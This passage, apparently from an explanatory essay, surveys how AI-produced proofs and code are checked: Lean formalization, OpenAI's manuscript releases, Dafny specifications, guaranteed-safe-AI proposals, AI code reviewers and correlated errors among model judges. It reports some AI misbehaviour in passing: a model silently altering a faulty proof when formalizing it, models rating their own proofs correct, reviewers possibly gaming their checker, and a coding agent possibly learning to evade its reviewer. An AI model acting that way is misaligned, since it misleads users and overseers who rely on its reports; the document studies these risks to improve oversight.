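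The kernel made no mistake here, and the formal statement probably contained none either. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev, who ran the system, believed the statement was faithful to the problem on the website. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao says that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom found the easy version in two problem collections from 1997 and speculated that Erdős had miswritten it. A reviewer who compared the Lean code with the website line by line would have found nothing wrong. To notice the discrepancy, a reviewer had to know the 1996 paper or find it odd that a problem open for 30 years had such a short solution.

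### When the proof and the paper differ

Lean checks a formal proof, not the paper in ordinary mathematical language that often comes with it, though people may assume it has checked both. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how the two can differ. They gave a model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled could conclude that the original argument was sound.

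The same thing happened on a much larger scale with a result that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. OpenAI said a model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Another bound differs in form and proof.

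They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas, because the kernel never checked those. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, since somebody would then have to check the translation. One remedy is to start with the formal proof. For Erdős problem 728, an AI system produced a Lean proof, and Sothanaphan (2026) wrote a readable version based on it in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

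### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the main results had no Lean proof. About 42% had one according to the repository and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which repeats the repository's figure, and about a third according to Quanta Magazine. The two counts may cover different things or date from different times, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formal proofs as it obtained them.

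OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the unformalized results may contain errors. It withdrew three of them within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. These counts are only a minimum for the number of faulty manuscripts, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day.

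Outside mathematicians have so far judged only parts of the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about those that lack a Lean proof. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about how to publish, has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

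Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have directed scarce attention to results whose proofs needed no reading. As a permanent rule, though, it would have a very high false alarm rate, because it would hold back every sound result that nobody had formalized. The argument for accepting that rate is that a model's confidence in an informal proof is a poor substitute for formal verification. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes how OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in an earlier challenge, First Proof, and had to retract its confidence in one after experts judged the proof incorrect.

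Some of the complaints concern matters that no proof checker tests, since Lean can confirm a theorem that is already known, badly explained or uninteresting. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. When OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results in August, each with a formal proof, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

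### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software, where the theorem is that a program meets its specification. In Dafny, a language designed for this, the programmer writes the specification next to the code and an automated solver tries to prove that the code satisfies it. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a widely used systems language, and Lean can serve for both programs and mathematics. Dafny and Verus save a lot of manual proving, but users have to trust a solver far larger than Lean's kernel. A Dafny specification for the sorting function discussed under testing looks like this:

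```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

The two `ensures` lines state the order and permutation requirements from the property-based test, but a program that passes verification meets them for every list, including those no generator would have produced. Without the permutation line, a program that always returned an empty list could also be verified.

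*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between the languages, so the gap doesn't show how much harder Lean is. On an older, easier Dafny task, where the model only adds proof hints to an existing program, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Given agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, these rates probably understate what current models can prove.

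Writing the specification is a separate skill. Ye and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Verina*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Only about half of the best model's specifications were both sound and complete, meaning they ruled out wrong outputs and allowed the right ones. The same model proved fewer than 5% of its programs correct in one attempt. Proving has improved quickly since then, partly because the kernel gives a model an immediate and reliable signal to learn from. Models have no such signal for whether a specification matches what the user wanted.

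*CLEVER* (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by withholding a human-written specification and requiring the model to prove that its own version is equivalent. This works well for a benchmark but is less useful in practice, since anyone who already had the right specification wouldn't need the model to write one.

Experts make mistakes of this kind as well. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems that researchers had formally verified and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions about the parts outside the proof, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified components such as the operating system or the network. This is fairly encouraging for proofs, because the faults were concentrated in a small part of each system, where a reviewer with limited time could start.

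### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds for the system within that world model. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people would review something small, here the world model and the specification, and would not need to understand how the much larger AI system works.

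The usual objection is that most of what people want from an AI system can't be stated formally. "Return the same numbers in order" can be, but "Do not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen" would need a formal account of what counts as help and which organisms are dangerous, and finding out which organisms are dangerous takes experiments. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is really a proof about a model of it. He expects guarantees only for rough approximations over short periods.

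Supporters of the proposal can answer that it doesn't require a complete theory of human values. A specification may cover a single kind of harm, and a world model may be built with deliberately cautious assumptions about whatever it leaves uncertain. This answer is reasonable for a system with narrow and well-understood effects, such as one that controls the voltage in a power grid. It is much weaker for an AI system that advises millions of people, because the harms are too varied to list.

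The quality of the world model also limits how much a guarantee can be worth. If the proof bounds the probability of harm at ε, and the world model has a probability δ of being wrong in a way that matters, then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a hundred, the bound is about 1%. Improving the proof to make ε a thousand times smaller would leave the bound almost unchanged. Lowering it much requires reducing δ, and that takes measurement and expert judgement about the world, which a kernel can't check.

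## Setting up a model to look for faults

Most AI-produced work comes with neither a formal proof nor a complete set of tests. A reviewer model can still read it and point out problems, including ones that nobody thought to write a test for. The value of its review depends on what it is told to look for, what it can see, whether it can run code, what evidence it must give and who acts on its findings. One common setup is adversarial review, in which the reviewer's only job is to find reasons the work is wrong.

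### From self-critique to CriticGPT

Early reviewer models assisted human reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had written to be misleading.

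The same models also learned to judge whether a summary had any flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with the ability to name the flaws, and found no clear evidence that the gap between the two was smaller in larger models. They concluded that a model may detect flaws that it doesn't state. An empty list of criticisms is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound, so it makes sense to ask the reviewer for an overall verdict as well.

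In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Training a critic requires people to rate its critiques, which is difficult if they don't know what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model rated highly. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

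CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to find, so, as with mutation testing, reviewers may catch ordinary mistakes at a different rate.

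The critics also invented bugs. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticized.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer false ones, mainly because they deleted some of its comments.

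In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may also have swayed people.

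CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and couldn't open other files. The reviewers that have since replaced it are agents that can search a whole project, run programs and comment directly on proposed changes. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and then led the write-up of OpenAI's newer reviewer in December 2025, says the earlier research shaped the new system but wasn't suitable for deployment.

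### What to tell the reviewer

The most basic setting is how sure the reviewer must be before it comments. OpenAI's team chose precision (the share of comments that are correct) over recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds), and accepted a modest loss of recall. Trębacz gives a formula for the value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

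The value is positive, and the comment worth making, when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to check a model's comment, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes, perhaps by prompting a needless edit. If missing the bug would waste five hours later, the comment is worth making even with a 10% chance of being right. If missing it would waste only 20 minutes, the chance has to be at least 86%. Telling the model to report only what it is sure of would therefore suppress many worthwhile warnings about serious bugs. It is better to require less certainty for serious bugs than for minor ones, although this relies on the model to estimate both the severity and its own chance of being right.

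Which faults are worth reporting also depends on the project. A spelling mistake in a comment may not be worth mentioning in a personal research notebook. OpenAI's reviewer therefore reads a file of instructions that users can edit for each project.

A reviewer that scores an author model's work during training needs different instructions from one that reviews real projects. OpenAI lets training reviewers be oversensitive, because no developer has to read their false alarms and the priority is catching as many mistakes as possible. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the developer wanted. Trębacz warns that using one reviewer for both jobs risks failure in both.

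### What the reviewer can see and run

The fastest approach is to give the reviewer only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. The reviewers in a project on Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, worked from the changed lines alone. This is enough to catch a mistake within those lines, but many faults depend on code elsewhere. For example, a change might make a function return nothing instead of an empty list. The new lines look harmless, but a function in another file that loops over the result will now crash. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find that function, and one that can also run code can confirm the crash.

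OpenAI compared these arrangements by having experienced engineers grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems from the changed lines alone but raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for code review made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. The grades are somewhat uncertain because, as Trębacz said in a talk on the system, even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain.

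Reviews take longer when the reviewing model has more access. Anthropic's code review system takes about 20 minutes per review on average, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The system assigns more agents to large or complex changes and gives trivial ones a light reading.

Even a reviewer with the whole repository may not know what the developer intended. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 470 discussions in which developers replied to an AI reviewer's comment but left it unresolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose, while in 67 the reviewer was simply wrong. In one discussion, the reviewer flagged an alert for staying on the screen too long, and the developer replied that this was intended.

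When human reviewers don't understand a piece of code, they often ask about it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code were requests to understand it, while more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement. Showing an AI reviewer the original request and any record of design decisions should prevent some misunderstandings. An explanation from the model that produced the work is less reliable, since it may repeat the misreading that caused the fault.

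### Checking whether the criticisms are real

A reviewer can reach the right verdict for a false reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a model to review mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. The reviewer had to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. If the reviewer's score was s′ and the mathematicians' score was s, the reward was

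1 − |s′ − s|.

Suppose a proof divides by zero in its fifth line, so the mathematicians give it 0. If the reviewer misses that error, objects to a valid step in the second line and also gives the proof 0, it still earns the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on whether its criticism is true.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the criticisms. It reads the problem, the proof and the review, and judges whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of reviews to provide its training data. The reviewer's reward then became

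(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the second model's rating of the review. In the example, m would be 0 if the second model recognized that the objection was false, and the reviewer would earn nothing. The average rating of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the reviewer may partly have learned to satisfy that model.

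The same arrangement reduced the need for mathematicians to label proofs. For each new proof, the system ran many reviews and had the second model check each reported fault several times. If the second model confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults in any review, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

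However, the second model can only remove false alarms. It checks only the faults the reviewer reports, so if every review misses the division by zero, the proof gets a perfect score.

Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. They reduced this tendency by rewarding the model for honest self-evaluation as well as for good proofs. According to the experts who graded its proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and each of those proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own reviews. This is good evidence that the method works on competition problems, which have short proofs and are known to have solutions. It may work less well on research papers, where proofs can be long and a problem may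 not have a solution.

Anthropic's code reviewer divides the work in a similar way. Some agents look for bugs, and the system verifies their findings before a developer sees them. Anthropic says its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because engineers may ignore a false finding without marking it.

### When reviewers reject sound work

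Without a step of this kind, asking a reviewer for more detail can make it perform worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty version of more than 700 short programs and asked whether each version met its written requirement. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a proposed fix.

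On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it answered only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and propose fixes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose less, from 26% to 34% and then 36%. Asking for an explanation without fixes slightly reduced false rejections by two of the other models. But on all three benchmarks in the study, all five models rejected more correct code under the longest prompt than under the shortest.

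In nearly half of the false rejections, the model reported a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task. The longest prompt may encourage this because the model has to give an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which could suggest there is a fault to find. Several of the models are old, and a current reviewer that can run code would probably do better. The result still shows that a longer explanation doesn't necessarily provide better evidence.

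Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the proposed fixes. If the original program and the "fixed" one both passed the tests and behaved the same way, their system overturned the rejection. In a separate set of runs on HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 71% to 23%, while the share of faulty programs it accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which already determine whether a program is correct. The improvement would probably be smaller for teams without such good tests, who have more need for a reviewer.

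Jin and Chen also suggest, without testing it, that a reviewer should cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong result. The reviewing system can then run that input and drop the comment if nothing goes wrong. This would work well for the crash described earlier, but requiring it for every comment would be a poor rule because no simple input reveals some real faults, such as a confusing design or a security weakness that depends on timing.

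### An example with mostly sound work

False alarms matter most when defects are rare. On HumanEval, GPT-4o with the yes-or-no prompt flags about 97.6% of defective code and 26.2% of sound code. If 50 of 1,000 code changes were defective, a reviewer with these rates would flag 49 defective changes and 249 sound ones, so 84% of its flags would be false even though it would miss only one defect.

With the longest prompt, the model catches all 50 defects but also flags 695 sound changes. That is one more defect than it catches with a shorter prompt, and 446 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes a developer 15 minutes, catching that one defect adds about 112 hours of work.

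A flag multiplies the odds that a change is defective by c/f. That is about 3.7 for the short prompt but only 1.4 for the long one, so a flag from the stricter, long-prompt reviewer is very weak evidence of a defect. Now suppose a second model checks each flag from the short prompt and keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, both assumed rates.

| Review | Defective changes flagged, of 50 | Sound changes flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are false |
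|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 49 | 249 | 84% |
| Explanation and proposed fix | 50 | 695 | 93% |
| Yes or no, then a check of each flag | 44 | 50 | 53% |

The check saves developers from 199 false alarms but discards five correct flags. That is probably a good trade for routine changes, but a team changing a payment system might prefer to investigate every flag.

### Who acts on the findings

If most flags are false, a reviewer that can block a change will mostly block sound work. Sending its findings straight back to the author model saves people's time, but the author model may then "repair" code that was correct. The usual arrangement is for the reviewer to comment and the developer to decide. This also produces data on how developers respond, though each study counts something different:

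| Source | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz, inside OpenAI | The author changes the code after a comment | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues, 341 open-source projects | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 300 open-source projects | The merged code adopts the reviewer's suggested code | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

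These rates don't measure the share of comments that are correct, so Codex's lower rate doesn't show that it is less accurate. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, and in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the comment without marking the discussion as resolved. The products also comment on different things. Functional defects accounted for 89% of Codex's resolved comments but 18% of Copilot's, which covered documentation and style far more often.

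The 16.6% is the strictest measure and probably understates how useful the comments were. Zhong and colleagues studied 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of these cases, but in 24% the developer fixed the problem differently, so the reviewer had still found something worth changing. About 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started received no reply, so there is even less evidence of whether most comments were useful.

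OpenAI also compared its reviewer's performance on human-written and AI-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work. The rates suggest that its comments are about as useful there, but they don't account for faults the reviewer missed.

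A second experiment tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code. Reducing the reviewer's computation worsened its performance more on Codex's code than on human code. Since the test contained only known bugs, it couldn't measure how many unknown bugs the reviewer missed, or whether the new faults the reviewer reported were real.

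Trębacz considers over-reliance a serious risk, because developers may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The reviewer now reads every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and Trębacz said in her talk that people had already started to rely on it in this way. She has seen fewer merged changes that need later bug fixes, which is encouraging, but she gives no figures. She also warns that Codex could learn to write code that its reviewer doesn't flag. Even without such learning, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss a mistake in review that it didn't recognize when writing.

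## Adding reviewers that do not share the same errors

The usual remedy for a reviewer that misses defects is to add another, but the second helps less the more it repeats the first one's mistakes. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers for most code changes. To reduce missed defects, he mainly proposes running several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and approving only what they agree on. He acknowledges that a model may have the same blind spots when it reviews code as when it writes it.

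### What a second acceptance adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 200 of them defective, the first reviewer accepts 760, including 40 defective ones. Suppose a second reviewer, which also catches 80% of defects and rejects 10% of sound changes, examines those 760, and a change goes ahead only if both reviewers accept it. If the two err independently, the second reviewer rejects 72 more sound changes and accepts 656 changes, of which 8, or about 1.2%, are defective. This is the same result as two runs of the check that misses at random.

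Now suppose the second reviewer misses 60% of the defects that the first one missed, because whatever hid them from one also hides them from the other. It catches only 16, and the residual defect rate is about 3.6%. The 60% is illustrative and doesn't come from a measurement. In general, if the second reviewer repeats a share m of the first one's misses and rejects a share g of the sound work that the first accepted, then

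residual defect rate = d(1−c)m / [d(1−c)m + (1−d)(1−f)(1−g)]

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second repeats (m) | Defects accepted | Changes accepted | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 8 | 656 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 664 | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 24 | 672 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 680 | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 40 | 688 | 5.8% |

In every row, the second reviewer would catch 80% of the original 200 defects if it worked alone, so testing it alone can't show which row applies. Acceptance by the second reviewer multiplies the odds that a change is defective by m/(1−g). With g at 0.1, adding this reviewer therefore improves the accepted work only if m is below 0.9. In every row, the two reviewers together also wrongly reject 152 of the 800 sound changes.

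Researchers often describe shared mistakes by an error correlation, written φ. It is 0 for reviewers that err independently and 1 for reviewers that always err on the same items. For two reviewers with the same catch rate,

m = (1 − c) + cφ,

so in this example an m of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

### Ways to make two reviews different

The easiest change is to have a new session of the same model review the work. The new session hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, so an earlier remark that "the input is always valid here" can't mislead it. But it has the same knowledge and habits. Giving it a different role, such as looking for ways to attack a program instead of checking its design, shifts its attention to different problems but doesn't add to its knowledge.

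A second reviewer that never sees the first one's verdict has to reach its own. Withholding the author model's explanation can likewise keep reviewers from repeating it, but withholding the original request as well can cause the misunderstandings described earlier.

A different model has different training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this reduces shared errors. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two runs of the same model and about 0.6 between two different models. Changing the model helped more than running it again, but most of the models' errors were still in the same direction.

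Another option is to gather a different kind of evidence, for example by running the program, because the result doesn't depend on either model's assessment of the code.

### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

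The 60% from HELM is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the calculation above is the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. Random choice is also a low baseline for judging agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement depends partly on how tempting a question's wrong options are.

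Shared mistakes matter most when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models using its own answers instead of the answer key. It overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, showed that this favouritism extends beyond a company's own models. They measured the similarity of two models as

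(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Without this adjustment any two good models would look alike, since two that are each right 90% of the time must agree by chance on at least 81% of questions. Nine judge models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% against 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

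Work from 2026 supports that trend on newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. Choosing different companies hardly helped, since the correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them.

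On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion, since the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

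*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56. At that accuracy, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The 60% figure happens to match the illustrative one above, though for a different task.

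The same study shows why a reviewer shouldn't be chosen for its difference alone. The errors of five smaller models had almost no correlation with those of leading models, but the smaller models were right only 66% of the time. Adding them to a panel of six leading models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the combined panel did best.

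Majority voting can also discard correct answers that only a minority gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A review process can avoid this by investigating any objection that comes with evidence, however many reviewers accept the work. Investigating objections doesn't help when every reviewer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in one group failed on about 3% of questions, much more often than the correlations between pairs of models implied. The rate was still higher than implied when the group had only one model from each company.

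These results come from answering questions and choosing between responses, and Kohli cautions that correlations may differ in code review. Shared errors could be harder to notice when looking for defects, because two reviewers that miss the same defect both fail to report it, while two models that get a multiple-choice question wrong may still reveal a problem by giving different answers.

### A second model against a second reading

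*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested defect finding directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. The 150 errors included false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song compared ten kinds of review, running each one three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in all. Four used Opus, in the original conversation or a new one. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request.

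| Reviews combined | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Opus, in separate new sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Opus, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| One by Opus, one by GPT-5.4, one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 of 150 (58.0%) |

The first Opus review found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second Opus review added 8, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29. The mixed pair therefore found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Opus reviews, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). GPT-5.4 still missed 69% of the errors that the first Opus review had missed (65 of 94), compared with 57% of all the planted errors, so the two models' misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict. Adding a third model raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 points.

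GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different one. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. Single reviews by GPT-5.4 and by Opus in a new session also didn't differ significantly on F1, a score that combines precision and recall (32.3% and 28.6%). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the original request, so using a different model didn't help when that model was weak.

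Starting a new session made little difference by itself. Opus scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation, which was again not significantly below its score in a new session. It did clearly worse, at 21.7%, when asked for another review in that conversation. Withholding the original request changed the other models' scores by three points or less, and Song didn't test whether those changes were significant.

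The best reviewer may also depend on the material. Opus did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code, while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials, with an F1 of 42.1% against 24.5%. Song reports these differences without a significance test. Using a different model as the reviewer also introduced some false alarms, often by flagging a real tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because the reviewer's training data didn't cover it.

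Song acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. An automated program decided whether a comment matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The program compared comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 first-round Opus reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted what Opus found. Real errors that nobody had planted were counted as false alarms. The Opus records lack the raw output, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain. The main comparison used one of the more favourable pairings. Across other rounds, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors. A check against another benchmark neither confirmed nor contradicted the result. The study has a single author and used only one author model, so it is modest evidence that a second capable model finds more errors than a repeat review by the first, and weak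 evidence about why.

### Ten approvals and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which AI reviewers all agreed on a wrong conclusion. Agarwal used more than 80 AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One reported flaw was that the library responded differently to two kinds of invalid input, which could help an attacker. Ten agents assigned to examine the report, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, all confirmed the flaw and gave it a moderate severity score.

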